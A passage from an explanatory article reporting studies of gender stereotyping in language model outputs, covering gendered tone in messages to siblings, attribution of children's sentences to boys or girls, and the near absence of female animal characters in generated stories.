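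In all 13 models, messages to women were generally more affectionate, polite and focused on relationships, while messages to men were more direct and focused on achievement. For example, Llama 3.3's message to a brother said that learning a language could be "a game-changer for our careers", while its message to a sister said it would be a chance to spend "quality time together". Newer models were not always more even-handed, as GPT-5 had a larger overall gap than GPT-4.1. GPT-4o's scoring may reflect its own gender associations, and words such as "bro" could have revealed the recipient's gender to it, but the contrast in the Llama 3.3 example is visible without automatic scoring.

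Bolzoni and Capraro found stereotypes in another harmless task, in which models imagined who had written a child's sentence, such as one about a favourite doll or a Superman figure. The models differed in which stereotype they followed more closely. Qwen3.6 attributed every stereotypically masculine sentence to a boy, but also about a quarter of the feminine ones. Mistral Small 4 attributed 16% of the feminine sentences to boys and about 39% of the masculine ones to girls, which was the highest rate of departure from a stereotype among the ten models.

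OLMo's lean towards women in stories about workers doesn't extend to every subject. *Neutrality Bites* tested six models on stories about talking animals, with openings such as "And then the bear said". According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), 57% of the animals in 23,800 continuations had no gender or were neutral, 41% were male and only 2% were female. OLMo 3, which often made workers women, made 85% of the animals neutral, 12% male and about 3% female. Avoiding gender reduced the number of male animals, but they still outnumbered female ones.
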